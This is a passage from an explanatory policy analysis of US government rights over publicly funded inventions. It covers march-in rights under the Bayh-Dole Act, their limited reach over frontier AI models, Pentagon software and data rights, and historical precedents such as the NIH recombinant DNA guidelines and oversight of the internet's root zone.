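The government can also use an invention covered by a US patent under 28 U.S.C. 1498, regardless of who paid for the research. The patent owner cannot stop the government, or a contractor working with its authorisation, and can only sue the government for reasonable compensation.

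In October 2001, after someone posted anthrax spores to politicians and newsrooms, the health secretary, Tommy Thompson, suggested that the government might buy generic copies of Bayer's antibiotic Cipro. Bayer soon cut its price to the government from about $1.77 a tablet to 95 cents, without anyone having to show that federal money had contributed to the drug.

Section 1498 is faster than march-in because the government can use the invention first and argue about payment later, but it covers only use by or for the government. A march-in licence could let a competitor sell to everybody, which is why campaigners for cheaper drugs have pursued it.

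### From petition to decision

Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug, has been the subject of several march-in petitions. According to GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2026), it could cost as much as $178,000 a year without insurance. One supporter of march-in told GAO that it sold for $30,000 to $57,000 in other wealthy countries. Three of its patents came from research at the University of California with grants from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Defense Department, and petitioners wrote to both departments between 2016 and 2021.

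The petitioners relied on the first ground. The Act defines practical application as using an invention so that its benefits are "available to the public on reasonable terms". The petitioners argued that the owner had never achieved this, even though pharmacies stocked the drug, because the American price was not reasonable.

An agency that takes a petition seriously first has to establish that it paid for the invention, which can mean comparing old grants, publications and patent filings. It then writes to the owner, who has thirty days to comment informally. If that does not resolve the matter, the agency issues a formal notice that sets out the facts behind its case and the scope of the proposed licence. The owner can reply in writing, and if the two sides dispute important facts, the agency holds a hearing with lawyers and witnesses. If the agency does not decide within the next ninety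 days, the proceeding lapses.

The Xtandi petitions never reached the formal stage. HHS rejected the 2021 petition in March 2023, stating that the drug was widely available. It also doubted that march-in would lower the price, given how long the proceedings would take and that the patents were due to expire between May 2026 and August 2027.

The second reason was fair in 2023 but would have been much weaker in 2016, when the first petition arrived and the patents had about ten years left. HHS could also have begun the process and let a court decide what "reasonable terms" means. No agency has completed a march-in, so no court has interpreted the grounds, and officials considering a petition have to guess how a judge would read them.

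### Whether a high price is a reason to march in

The text partly supports the petitioners, because the terms of a sale normally include the price and a drug that patients cannot afford is not available to them in practice. But the first ground mainly concerns owners who leave an invention unused, and Xtandi is in use. Bayh and Dole wrote to the *Washington Post* in 2002 that they had not intended the law to let the government set prices. A court might give that letter little weight, since Congress voted on the text and the sponsors wrote the letter two decades later.

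Two administrations have taken opposite approaches to whether price can justify march-in. In January 2021, near the end of Trump's first term, NIST, which writes the Act's regulations, proposed a rule that price alone could not justify it. President Biden told the agency to reconsider, and it dropped that provision from the final rule in 2023. In December 2023, NIST published draft guidance that would let agencies consider price under two grounds for march-in, practical application and health or safety.

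The two positions are closer than they look, because the guidance treated price as one factor among several. It gave agencies no method for recognising an unreasonable price. Of its eight hypothetical examples, three concerned drug development, but only the two about water purification and respiratory masks discussed price.

GAO counted 51,762 public comments on the guidance, about 91 percent of them supportive. However, 98 percent of all the comments followed one of nine templates, and people submitted one supportive template 42,587 times. Of the 1,022 comments that people wrote themselves, 656 (64 percent) supported the guidance. All 52 universities that commented opposed it. Of these figures, the 64 percent is the best guide to the views of people who had thought about the guidance, though it reflects only those who chose to comment.

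Some officials in the departments that helped draft the guidance told GAO that they, too, disagreed with including price. NIST revised the text in 2024, but in December 2025 it had no date for finalising it, citing a lack of consensus and the change of administration.

### How few drugs march-in could make cheaper

An agency that wanted to use march-in rights against high prices would find few suitable drugs. In a 2024 study that GAO summarises, Lisa Ouellette and Bhaven Sampat examined the 883 new drugs that American regulators approved from 1985 through 2022 and found that 68 had at least one patent acknowledging federal support. Federally funded patents entirely covered only 18 drugs, or 2 percent of the total.

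That stricter test matters because a drug often has several patents, for example one on the active ingredient and others on the tablet or the method of treatment. If the company developed just one of the patented inventions with its own money, it can use that patent to block a generic version even after the government has licensed the rest. HHS researchers found that of 63 drugs with a federally funded patent still in force, 50 also had other patents.

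The true number is probably somewhat above 18, since patent owners do not always disclose federal support. But not every patent that mentions federal money covers a subject invention, and an agency would still have to establish one of the four grounds. The study also covered only drugs that chemists can synthesise, not vaccines or antibodies. These limitations probably do not change the conclusion that march-in would help some patients a great deal but do little about drug prices in general.

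### The Harvard letter

On 8 August 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Harvard's president that the department was starting an immediate review of the university's compliance with the Act. According to *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause*, an analysis by the patent law firm MBHB, he also wrote that the department was beginning the process of licensing Harvard's patents to others under section 203 and would separately take title under section 202 to inventions the university had not disclosed or claimed in time. Lutnick alleged that Harvard had also neglected the preference for American industry and had not done enough to get its inventions used.

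Much of the coverage confused march-in rights with the power to take ownership. Patel and Yoon, for instance, described march-in as a way for agencies to take ownership of intellectual property. Under section 203, however, an agency can only require the patent owner to grant licences or grant them itself, and the owner keeps the patent.

Lutnick gave Harvard until 5 September to list every patent that came from federal funding, with its disclosure date, current use and licensing terms. He did not name any patent that Harvard had mishandled. A university spokesperson called the move retaliation and told the Taipei Times (2025) that Harvard was fully committed to complying with the Act. The administration had already suspended more than $2 billion of Harvard's research funding in a wider fight that began over allegations of antisemitism on campus.

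The march-in part of the letter had serious legal problems. Agencies are supposed to raise their concerns informally with the owner before starting a proceeding, and Lutnick did not do this, according to JD Supra's *Are University Patents at Risk of Appropriation by the Government?* The law firm Quarles adds in *March-In Rights Revisited* that only the agency that funded an invention can march in on it. Many of Harvard's patents came from its medical school, where the main federal funder is the NIH, which is part of HHS, not the Commerce Department. The threat to take title was more plausible, since a late disclosure is easier to prove than an unmet health need.

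A year later, the government had still not marched in. Woodson wrote in the summer of 2026 that agencies had never used the power. The wider dispute has continued in a separate case about Harvard's research grants, which a court ordered the government to restore. In October 2026, government lawyers defended the cuts mainly by disputing the lower court's jurisdiction, according to Harvard Magazine's *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026).

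### Whether an unused power still works

Supporters of march-in rights say the power is useful even when no agency exercises it. Several people and groups told GAO that it is valuable as leverage, and officials at the Defense Department, NASA and the NIH had said much the same in 2009. An owner who knows that an agency could license the invention to a competitor has a reason to develop it promptly and avoid shortages.

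Others argue that the threat of march-in discourages companies from licensing federally funded inventions at all. Commenting on the 2023 guidance, 29 universities warned that march-in based on price would make their inventions harder to license, and 32 were particularly worried about start-ups and small businesses. Brian O'Shaughnessy, a patent lawyer who chairs the Bayh-Dole Coalition's board, told Higher Ed Dive that seizing Harvard's patents would increase the risk of licensing any university technology with federal support.

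The threat of march-in can lead a company to lower its price or to give up the licence, and both effects depend on how likely the company thinks march-in is. Suppose it expects $500 million from an exclusive licence and would lose half of that if an agency licensed a competitor. If it puts the chance of march-in at 2 percent, its expected loss is $5 million, which is too small to make it lower its price much or give up the licence. At 40 percent, the expected loss is $100 million, and both effects become serious. It is therefore hard to argue that the threat would make companies lower their prices without deterring any of them from taking licences.

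Supporters can avoid this problem by making the grounds for march-in clear enough that a company knows how to avoid it. A speeding fine deters speeding without deterring driving, because drivers know the limit. The domestic manufacturing rule is similarly clear, since a company can read in its licence that it must make the product in the United States. The 2023 guidance was unclear because it left "unreasonable" undefined. Lutnick's letter was worse, since Harvard could not tell which patents were at fault. Justin Mendoza, whose organisation campaigns for affordable medicines and supports march-in on drugs, called it an apparent abuse of the Act.

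The closest thing to a test of the deterrence argument comes from the NIH, which in 1989 began to require reasonable prices in agreements under which companies worked with its own scientists. Companies objected, and the NIH dropped the requirement in 1995. The number of agreements then rose sharply, as opponents of price-based march-in often point out. Their critics reply that part of the increase came from a simpler kind of agreement for sharing research materials, which the NIH introduced at about the same time. The episode suggests that price conditions put some companies off, but it does not show how many. It is also an imperfect comparison, because those companies faced an explicit condition, whereas no agency had ever used march-in rights.

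The universities earn money from licensing, so their predictions of harm also deserve some caution. Universities have licensed inventions in large numbers since march-in became law in 1980, so its existence has not done obvious damage. But it has probably not achieved much either, because after a dozen refusals the owner of an expensive drug had little reason to expect the government to use it. The Cipro episode went differently because the government wanted the drug for itself, needed it urgently and did not have to prove anything about research grants.

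Zhang reports that in 2024 Paul Dabbar and Ted Garrish, who have since taken senior posts in the Trump administration, proposed a use of march-in further from its text, which was to stop Chinese entities from illegally acquiring federally funded discoveries. It is hard to see how this would work, because march-in lets an agency add a licensee, and someone already using an invention without permission does not need a licence to continue.

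## Whether march-in rights could reach a frontier AI model

No agency has yet used march-in rights, and one that tried would find very little in a frontier AI model to use them on. The rights cover only subject inventions, which are those a recipient made under a US federal funding agreement. The patent would also have to be unexpired, because GAO points out that an agency has no reason to march in once anyone can use the invention without a licence. The developer's model would have to depend on the invention too, or the developer could ignore the proceeding.

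| Item | Patent? | In force? | Made under a US federal agreement? | Do frontier models depend on it? | What would a march-in licence change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PageRank, a way of ranking web pages (Stanford) | Yes | No, expired in 2018 | Yes, NSF | No | Nothing, since anyone may use it |
| FinFET transistor (University of California) | Yes | No, expired around 2020 | Yes, DARPA | Yes, through the chips | Nothing, since anyone may use it |
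| Memory-saving training methods (Purdue) | Applied for | Until 2041 if granted | Apparently | No sign of it | More companies could use the methods |
| Dropout, a training method (Toronto, now Google) | Yes | Until about 2033 | No sign of it | Not much | March-in does not apply |
| Transformer (Google) | Yes | Until about 2038 | No sign of it | Yes | March-in does not apply |
| Model weights | No | – | No | They are the model | March-in does not apply |
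| Training data | No | – | Mostly not | Yes | March-in does not apply |
| Developer's own code | Mostly secret | – | No | Yes | March-in does not apply |

### Patents that came from federal money

PageRank is the most clearly documented case. *Method for node ranking in a linked database* describes ranking each web page by the chance that someone clicking links at random will end up there, so a link from a popular page counts for more than one from an obscure page. Larry Page applied for the patent in January 1998, months before he co-founded Google. The patent lists an NSF grant and includes a statement that the government "has certain rights in the invention". Stanford, which owned the patent, also gave the NSF a written licence confirming those rights.

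The NSF could in principle have exercised march-in rights over PageRank, the method behind Google's search engine, until the patent expired. It would have struggled to find legal grounds, since Google was clearly using the invention. Had it succeeded, another search engine could have used the method, and Google would have carried on as before. A language model does not need PageRank, though a developer might use similar rankings to choose web pages for training.

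The transistor patent is much closer to today's AI. *Finfet transistor structures having a double gate channel extending vertically* (Hu, King and colleagues, 2002) describes a way to make a FinFET. A transistor is a switch in which a gate controls the current through a channel. When engineers shrank the channel below about 100 nanometres, the gate began to lose control of it. In a FinFET, the channel stands up as a thin fin with the gate on both sides, which restores much of that control. According to IEEE's *Double-gate FETs*, the FinFET has been the dominant design for high-performance chips since roughly the 22-nanometre generation. Those chips include the processors that trained most of today's language models.

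DARPA paid for the work under a contract with the University of California, so the patent meets every condition except that it has expired. The university applied for it in October 2000, and its twenty-year term ended about two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Even while the patent was in force, a march-in licence would have gone to another chip manufacturer, not an AI developer. Manufacturers may also have been able to avoid the patent, because IEEE dates the double-gate idea to a 1984 paper.

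Purdue University has a more recent invention that might still qualify. In *Weight Streaming*, Ahmed and Siskind offer two methods for training large networks on graphics chips with limited memory. Backpropagation needs the intermediate results of the network's prediction, which can exceed the chip's memory. One method reduces how many of these results the chip has to store. The other moves data between the chip and the computer's main memory, which can be a hundred times larger.

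Purdue marks its 2021 patent applications as government-funded but does not name the agency. For earlier work by Jeffrey Siskind, the Purdue Research Foundation lists the NSF, DARPA, a US intelligence research agency and Science Foundation Ireland. Irish funding would not by itself remove the US government's rights, which depend on whether the inventors did the work under a federal agreement. But Purdue rates the technology at three on a nine-point readiness scale, roughly a laboratory proof of concept, and frontier developers have other ways to save memory. Marching in would make it easier for more companies to train large models on cheap hardware.

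### Patents that Google owns

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), all at the University of Toronto, introduced dropout, which randomly switches off half of a network's feature detectors for each training example. No detector can then rely on a few particular others, and the network does better on data it has not seen. Google bought a start-up from three of the Toronto researchers in 2013 and owns the patent *System and method for addressing overfitting in a neural network* (Hinton, Krizhevsky and colleagues, 2016). The patent contains no statement of US federal funding. Canadian agencies probably supported the laboratory, but the Bayh-Dole Act covers only American funding agreements. Dropout also matters less than it did, because developers now train the largest models on so much text that they are less prone to memorising it.

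The transformer patent matters far more. In *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks*, Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues (2020) claim a system that produces a sequence step by step, using attention to draw on earlier positions. Almost every language model generates text in roughly this way. Google first applied for the patent in May 2017, about three weeks before its researchers published the transformer paper.

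The patent lists the Montreal attention paper and the long short-term memory paper among earlier work, but citing a publicly funded paper gives the paper's funder no rights in the new invention. Under *Stanford v. Roche*, the Act covers only dealings between the government and its contractors, and the patent contains no sign that Google was a contractor for this work.

Patent owners sometimes leave out the funding statement, so a missing one does not prove that no federal money was involved. GAO also lists computer technology among the fields where federally funded research produces many patents. Frontier developers probably use some inventions covered by unexpired, federally funded patents, even though the federal share of new AI patents is now small. However, a patent on one way to save memory or speed up a calculation would give an agency little power, because developers can usually switch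 to another.

### Published ideas and secret weights

March-in rights cannot reach most of the publicly funded ideas in a language model, because researchers published them openly without patenting them. American law gives inventors a year after publication to apply for a patent, so an agency cannot obtain patents on those ideas now. The Toronto group that described dropout in July 2012 met that deadline, filing its first application in December.

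Useful research often reaches companies without a patent licence. Hazy Research (2023), a Stanford laboratory, published the code for FlashAttention, which lets models handle much longer texts. The laboratory has heard that OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia use it. Even if federal money paid for FlashAttention, a march-in licence would give nothing new to companies that can already download and use the code.

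The weights fall outside march-in rights for a different reason. The Act defines an invention, apart from new plant varieties, as something that patent law can protect, and a file of learned numbers is very unlikely to qualify. Most developers also prefer secrecy to the disclosure that a patent requires, and they protect their code with copyright. The training data is largely other people's writing, which nobody can patent either. Even if an agency forced a developer to license a patented training method, the licensee would get permission to use the method but no copy of the weights, code or data.

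### Why another licence would not make a model safer

Suppose the NSF had funded the transformer, so that Google's patent covered a subject invention. If the NSF exercised its march-in rights, Google would have to license the design to a competitor but could keep using it. If the concern was that Google released models without enough testing, the license would not change that, and it would add a second company that might do the same.

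The health or safety ground does not solve this, because it concerns unmet needs. A model that helps people break into hospital computers is dangerous because people can get it, and licensing another supplier would make it easier to get.

The Act lets an agency choose a "responsible applicant" and set terms that are reasonable under the circumstances. The agency might use those terms to require the new licensee to test its models before release. But they would bind only the licensee, not the owner of the invention.

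March-in could help when the invention is a safety method. For example, a university might use federal money to develop a way of detecting stolen model weights and license it exclusively to one developer. If other developers needed the method and could not get it, the health or safety ground would fit fairly well, and an agency could make the method available to all of them, though it could not make anyone use it.

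### If the government owned the patent

The government would need to own the patent to keep a technology away from someone. It could reserve ownership in advance by determining that exceptional circumstances exist, or take title from a recipient that failed to disclose the invention properly. It could then refuse to license the patent or license it only to companies that agreed to safety terms.

Title to a patent as broad as Google's on the transformer would give the government a powerful tool. Anyone who ran a transformer in the United States without a licence would risk a lawsuit until about 2038, unless they found a design the patent didn't cover. But Google invented the transformer, apparently with its own money, so the government has no way to take title to the patent.

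Owning a patent also doesn't guarantee that a court will enforce it. In 2019 the US government sued the drug company Gilead over federally owned patents on using medicines to prevent HIV infection. A jury found the patents invalid in 2023, and the two sides settled in 2025.

A patent on a training method, the kind a university is more likely to produce, would be weaker still. Developers train in private, so the government might never learn that one was using the method. They could also train in another country, where an American patent does not apply. The law restricts imports of products made abroad by a patented process, but in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) a federal appeals court held that this rule covers physical goods and not information. Model weights are information, so a developer could probably bring them into the country without infringing the patent.

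### Rights in software and data under defence contracts

Contracts offer a more direct route than patents. When the Pentagon pays for software or technical data under an ordinary procurement contract, its regulations determine what it may do with them, based mainly on who funded their development.

| Who paid for development | Pentagon's standard rights | What the rights allow |
|---|---|---|
| The government alone | Unlimited rights | Use, change and release for any purpose |
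| The government and the company | Government purpose rights, usually for five years and then unlimited | Share with other contractors for government work, but not for commercial use |
| The company alone | Restricted rights for software, limited rights for technical data | Mainly internal use, with tight limits on copying and sharing |
| The company, for software it sells commercially | The company's usual licence | Whatever that licence permits, if it is lawful and meets the agency's needs |

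Frontier developers build their models with private money and sell access to them commercially, so the Pentagon would normally get the same terms as any other customer. The terms are harder to settle when it pays a developer to adapt a model for military work. The regulations divide software into its smallest practical parts and set the terms for each part according to who paid for it. The part the Pentagon paid for is easy to identify if the developer stores the adaptation as a separate add-on, but if the developer retrains the whole model, many or all of the weights change slightly and no one can identify that part.

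It is unclear whether the rules treat weights as computer software, databases or technical data. They were written long before anyone sold language models. Weights are unlike ordinary software because they run only together with a program, but they aren't a collection of facts either. Contract drafters can avoid the dispute by naming the weights and stating what the government may do with them.

The standard rights also concern what the government may do with its own copy. The company usually keeps ownership and may sell the same software to anyone else, and the rights do not let the Pentagon delay a commercial release. They could still help with safety, because a government that holds the weights can test the model without asking the developer each time. But the contract has to require delivery of the weights, because the Pentagon has no copy to test if it only buys access to a model on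 the developer's servers.

The University of California holds that it must generally own the results of sponsored research. A university that trained a model with a federal grant would therefore expect to own the weights, and the agency would normally get the right to use the data and publications the grant produced. To control the model's release, the agency would have to ask for that control in the award.

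### The Pentagon's agreements of 2025

The Pentagon hired frontier developers in 2025 without using ordinary procurement contracts. In June it gave OpenAI a prototype other transaction agreement, worth up to $200 million, to develop AI for warfighting and administration, according to DefenseScoop. In July it made awards with the same ceiling to Anthropic, Google and xAI, and Anthropic also described its award as a prototype other transaction agreement.

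NASA received the power to make other transaction agreements in 1958, and Congress has gradually extended it to more agencies. Woodson writes in Issues in Science and Technology that some agencies now use it more often. Most of the government's procurement rules don't apply to these agreements. Neither does the Bayh-Dole Act, so the government doesn't automatically get a government-use licence, march-in rights or the power to take title to an undisclosed invention. The standard clauses on software and data also don't apply by default. The two sides can include any of these terms, but a government negotiator has to ask for them.

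The Pentagon's short announcement gave no terms on software, data or inventions. OpenAI published one condition, that all uses under the agreement had to be consistent with its own policies, and Breaking Defense (2025) noted that these policies prohibit some uses. A limit on use is a kind of safety term, so in this case the developer set a safety term for the government.

The agreement was also worth much less than the $200 million in the headlines, which OpenAI called a ceiling. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists its potential value at just under $2 million and records an extension from June 2026 to June 2027. That amount would not persuade a frontier developer to accept an expensive restriction on its commercial models.

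### What new drafting could secure

Negotiators can use the flexibility that lets them omit the government's usual rights to add terms that those rights never included. A future agreement could require the developer to let government evaluators test a model before delivery, to report serious incidents within three days and to meet a security standard for the weights. It could also give the Pentagon a copy of the adapted model for further testing.

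Such terms would be narrow, because the law allows prototype agreements only for work directly relevant to the military's effectiveness or its equipment. A clause about the release of a consumer chatbot would be hard to justify on those grounds. But the military version usually starts from the same underlying model as the commercial one, so a dangerous ability found in one would often be present in the other. The agreement could require the developer to tell the government which of its other products share that model.

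What the government pays limits the terms it can negotiate. Suppose a testing requirement would delay a commercial launch and cost the developer $50 million. The developer would refuse the requirement for a $2 million prototype, but it might accept if it expected at least $50 million in extra profit from later work. Pentagon officials can offer that prospect because the law lets them follow a successful, competitively awarded prototype with a production contract without another competition. They would have to put the testing terms in the prototype agreement or make them a condition of the production contract, because the developer has much less reason to agree once it has won both.

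Even a well-drafted agreement expires, and the officials who negotiate the next one may care more about getting a model quickly than about testing it.

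## Cases where public funding did carry rules or control

American agencies have several times set rules for a technology that public money helped to create. The best-known examples concern genetic engineering, drug prices, the internet's address system, chip-making machines and nuclear power. This selection favours the funding argument, because people remember these cases for the control the government obtained, and most publicly funded technologies would show much less. Even so, the important details of each case are what the public paid for, how the rule took effect, whom it bound, who escaped it and how it ended.

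### Safety rules for genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared this might create a dangerous microbe and called for a pause, and in 1976 the NIH issued safety guidelines for the work. These guidelines are the closest precedent for AI safety terms because they require review before a risky project starts, secure containment and accident reports.

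The NIH has revised the guidelines many times. Under the current version (NIH, 2024), each institution appoints a biosafety committee, which must approve many experiments before they begin. A few of the riskiest also need NIH approval. Researchers must match the laboratory's containment to the danger, and the institution must report any significant accident or violation within 30 days.

The NIH's genetic engineering guidelines are a funding condition. An institution that takes NIH money for genetic engineering has to apply them to all its research of that kind, whoever pays for it. If a university has a $200,000 NIH grant to alter yeast and a drug company pays it $20 million for a separate project on engineered viruses, both projects have to follow the guidelines. If the company's project breaks them, the NIH can suspend its genetic engineering grants across the university. Martin Cline of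 the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal grants after he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approvals.

If a university develops genetically engineered material with NIH money, the NIH guidelines also cover later tests of that material in people, but only if the university sponsors or takes part in the tests. Only providing the material does not count as taking part, so a company that takes no NIH money can receive it, test it alone and stay outside the guidelines. AI developers have an even weaker link to the funded research, since they drew mostly on published papers.

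The NIH encourages companies without NIH funding to follow its recombinant DNA guidelines but does not require it. Many biotechnology firms said they complied, partly to head off legislation, though nobody inspected them. Bills in Congress in 1977 and 1978 would have bound everyone, but none passed. In 1977 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, required everyone doing recombinant DNA research in the city to follow the guidelines, including companies that had never taken a federal grant. A private laboratory in Cambridge therefore had to obey rules that one in the next town could ignore.

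### Risky virus research since 2014

The same gap appeared when officials began to worry about gain-of-function research, which makes a virus or other agent more dangerous in order to study it. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) followed a series of accidents at the government's own laboratories. Federal agencies stopped new funding for certain experiments on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. They could only ask other researchers to stop. BioWorld's *Regulatory front* (2014) reported that officials encouraged a voluntary pause regardless of who funded the work. NIH lifted the funding pause in December 2017.

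The United States has no general federal law on laboratory safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) identifies one partial exception, a programme that controls who may possess, use or transfer certain dangerous agents and toxins. The programme also covers private laboratories, because it is based on a statute.

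President Trump's executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, signed on 5 May 2025, requires agencies to write penalties into every federal life-science grant and contract. A researcher who violates the terms, or the researcher's whole institution, can lose current funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. For privately funded work, Trump instead told officials to produce a strategy within 180 days and to propose legislation wherever they lacked the authority to carry it out. He was in effect acknowledging that the president might not be able to regulate private laboratories without Congress.

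The policy that followed, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came more than eight months after the president's deadline. It bans federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research. According to a footnote, stopping all such work in the country would take further legislation, which a working group would explore. Institutions that receive federal life-science money must now report relevant privately funded projects to their main funding agency every year. Institutions without such money are "strongly encouraged" to set up similar checks, and the policy warns that not doing so could affect their chances of federal funding later. The ban leaves out purely computational research, such as using software to design a new virus, unless it involves a foreign country or organisation of concern.

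A rule for grant recipients can also influence the companies that sell to them. Under a White House policy of November 2026, researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check every order of 50 or more DNA letters for dangerous sequences, verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, points out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that suppliers with both federally funded and other customers may end up screening everyone, though nothing requires them to. A supplier that sells only to private laboratories has little reason to bear the cost. The nonprofit wants Congress to cover all suppliers, and bills in both chambers would do so.

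The original arrangement is still in place after fifty years. In August 2026 the NIH (2026) proposed a replacement for the guidelines that would also cover natural pathogens and toxins, but it would still apply only to institutions that the NIH supports.

### A fair-price clause for drugs

The NIH's requirement of reasonable drug prices, which opponents of march-in often cite, was more a claim to a return than a claim to control. It is still relevant here because its supporters openly relied on the funding argument. According to the Congressional Research Service (1994), they reasoned that federal money and research help to develop new drugs, and that this entitles the government to some consideration on cost.

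The price of AZT, the first approved treatment for HIV, was part of the reason the NIH adopted its "reasonable pricing" clause in 1989, according to CancerNetwork. Jerome Horwitz first made the compound in 1964 with an NIH grant, and government scientists later helped show that it worked against the virus. But the drug company Burroughs Wellcome held the patent on using AZT to treat HIV, and in 1987 it charged patients around $8,000 a year or more.

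The NIH's "reasonable pricing" clause called for a reasonable relationship between a product's price, the public investment in it and the public's health needs. *PHS/NIH Abandons "Reasonable Pricing" Licensing/CRADA Policy* (Antiviral Agents Bulletin, 1995) reports that the clause appeared in essentially all the agency's exclusive licences and cooperative research agreements. A company that signed a cooperative agreement could usually negotiate a licence to what the government's scientists invented. The clause did not apply to AZT because Burroughs Wellcome had signed nothing that contained it, but the company did cut the drug's price under pressure from patients and politicians.

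Love (2024), in *KEI Comments on NIH Proposal*, lists two drugs to which the NIH applied its reasonable-pricing clause, the HIV drug ddI and the cancer drug Taxol, both sold by Bristol-Myers Squibb. Other companies refused to sign. The trade publication Pink Sheet reported that Merck was understood to have told the NIH it would not join any agreement with such a clause. Harold Varmus, the NIH's director, dropped the clause in 1995, arguing that it made new products less likely and that a reasonable price is no use without a product. In its announcement, the NIH also noted that no law required or expressly authorised the clause.

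Conservatives for Property Rights, an advocacy coalition, counted 42 cooperative agreements in 1989 and an average of 32 a year over the next six years. After the NIH withdrew the clause, the number rose to 87 in 1996 and 153 in 1997. On those figures, the clause drove away about a quarter of the NIH's industrial partners, and dropping it brought in several times as many.

Knowledge Ecology International (2021), which campaigns for cheaper medicines, found that 121 of the 153 agreements in 1997 were for the supply of research materials, a type that did not exist before 1996. The other 32 were standard agreements, the same number as in 1995, when the clause was still in use. If the clause had been keeping companies away from standard agreements, the number of those agreements should have risen once it was gone.

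This rebuttal seems right that the jump mostly reflects a new category of paperwork, but it does less to show that the clause was harmless. Two years is a short time for companies to plan new collaborations, and some that would once have signed a standard agreement may have chosen the simpler kind, which would hide a recovery in standard agreements. The 1989 baseline is weak because it covers a single year, only three years after Congress created these agreements. Counting agreements also gives a trivial one the same weight as one that might lead to a major drug. Merck's refusal is probably better evidence of deterrence than any of the totals, though it comes from one company with an interest in getting rid of the clause.

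Members of Congress tried and failed to restore the clause between 1996 and 1999. In 2024 the NIH proposed a milder policy of asking companies that license its inventions for a plan to make the resulting products accessible to patients.

### The internet's root directory

When someone types a web address, their computer may have to consult a chain of directories to find the right machine. The root zone file, at the top of that chain, lists every top-level domain, such as .com or .uk, and the computers that hold the directory for each. Whoever controls that file could in principle make a whole country's domain unreachable.

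The arrangements for managing the internet's names and numbers grew out of research funding. DARPA paid Jon Postel and colleagues at the University of Southern California to keep the lists. In 1992 the NSF signed a cooperative agreement with a company called Network Solutions to register names, and at first paid the company for the work. From 1995 it let the company charge users $50 a year for each name, on condition that 30 percent went into a fund for the internet's infrastructure. A federal judge ruled in 1998 that the 30 percent was a tax that Congress had not authorised. Congress then passed a law to approve it.

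The system was still informal. In January 1998 Postel asked the operators of eight root servers, the computers that distribute the root zone file, to copy it from his machine instead of the one Network Solutions ran. They did so, and he reversed the change within days after the White House objected. The operators followed him because they trusted him, and several had no contract requiring them to follow anyone.

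The Commerce Department took over the NSF's agreement later that year. Its telecommunications agency, NTIA, then supervised the root through two agreements. NTIA's *Verisign Cooperative Agreement* describes the first, under which Network Solutions, and later its buyer Verisign, edited the file and distributed it to the root servers. The second, GAO explains, was a contract with the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the nonprofit that coordinated the internet's names and numbers. ICANN proposed changes to the file, the department authorised them and Verisign carried them out. Organisations in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan ran three of the thirteen root servers without any such agreement with the department.

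In 2014 the department announced that it would hand its role to an international group of companies, governments and technical experts. Opponents in Congress objected that this would give away public property, which the Constitution lets only Congress do. The government had paid for the early system and supervised the root zone file for almost two decades. Even so, the Benton Institute's *Property Implications of Proposed Transition of U.S. Government Oversight* reproduces GAO's finding that neither the domain name system nor the file was likely to be government property. That finding is probably the most direct official answer to the funding argument.

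The contract with ICANN expired on 1 October 2016, after a judge refused four states' request to stop the handover. That month, NTIA's *Amendment to Financial Assistance Award* (2016) released Verisign from all its root zone duties under the agreement. The amendment uses the standard form for federal grants and lists the government's share of the cost as $0.00.

The government's cooperative agreement with Verisign survives because it also covers .com, the most valuable domain. CircleID's *U.S. Government Extends Its Cooperative Agreement With Verisign* (2018) reports that the first Trump administration amended the agreement that year to remove Obama-era price controls and add a commitment to content neutrality in the domain name system. That commitment is close to the opposite of a safety term, since it discourages Verisign from using its position to police website content.

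In 2024 the department wanted to revisit .com prices. Davidson (2024), who ran its telecommunications agency, wrote to Verisign about finding solutions acceptable to both sides, but they couldn't agree on any. According to the official statement in TipRanks' *NTIA announces renewal of cooperative agreement with Verisign*, any change needed both sides' consent, and the department had no authority to set prices itself. The agreement renewed automatically that November on its existing terms.

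Of the five cases, the root directory gives the funding argument the most support. An agreement that began as research support still binds Verisign more than thirty years later, long after the government stopped paying. But Verisign accepted the agreement's terms to keep running .com, and the department can't add to them on its own.

### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

The most advanced chips, including those that train frontier models, are made with machines that print circuit patterns using extreme-ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. *How ASML Got EUV* traces much of the underlying research to the United States, where DARPA, the national laboratories and companies such as Intel and IBM spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it over several decades.

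Public money built the Energy Department's laboratories and paid for some of the early work on the lithography technology. When federal support for it ran out in the mid-1990s, the chip industry took over. *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology* (Schacht and McLoughlin, 1998) describes a March 1997 agreement between three of the laboratories and a consortium led by Intel that included Motorola and Advanced Micro Devices. The companies agreed to pay $250 million over three years, which *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (Semiconductor Digest, 1997) describes as all of the laboratories' development costs.

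The EUV-LLC project is an awkward precedent because private companies were paying a public laboratory. The government had a say because it owned the laboratories and could decide who worked with them. It used that power when foreign manufacturers wanted to join. ASML signed a contract with the consortium in June 1999 (Photonics Online, *ASML Joins EUV-LLC Team*, 1999), while its Japanese rival Nikon stayed outside. To win approval, ASML reportedly promised to manufacture and do research in the United States and to buy 55 percent of its components from American suppliers.

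These terms protected American jobs and suppliers. As far as published accounts show, they did not restrict whom ASML could sell to, the kind of control that later mattered most.

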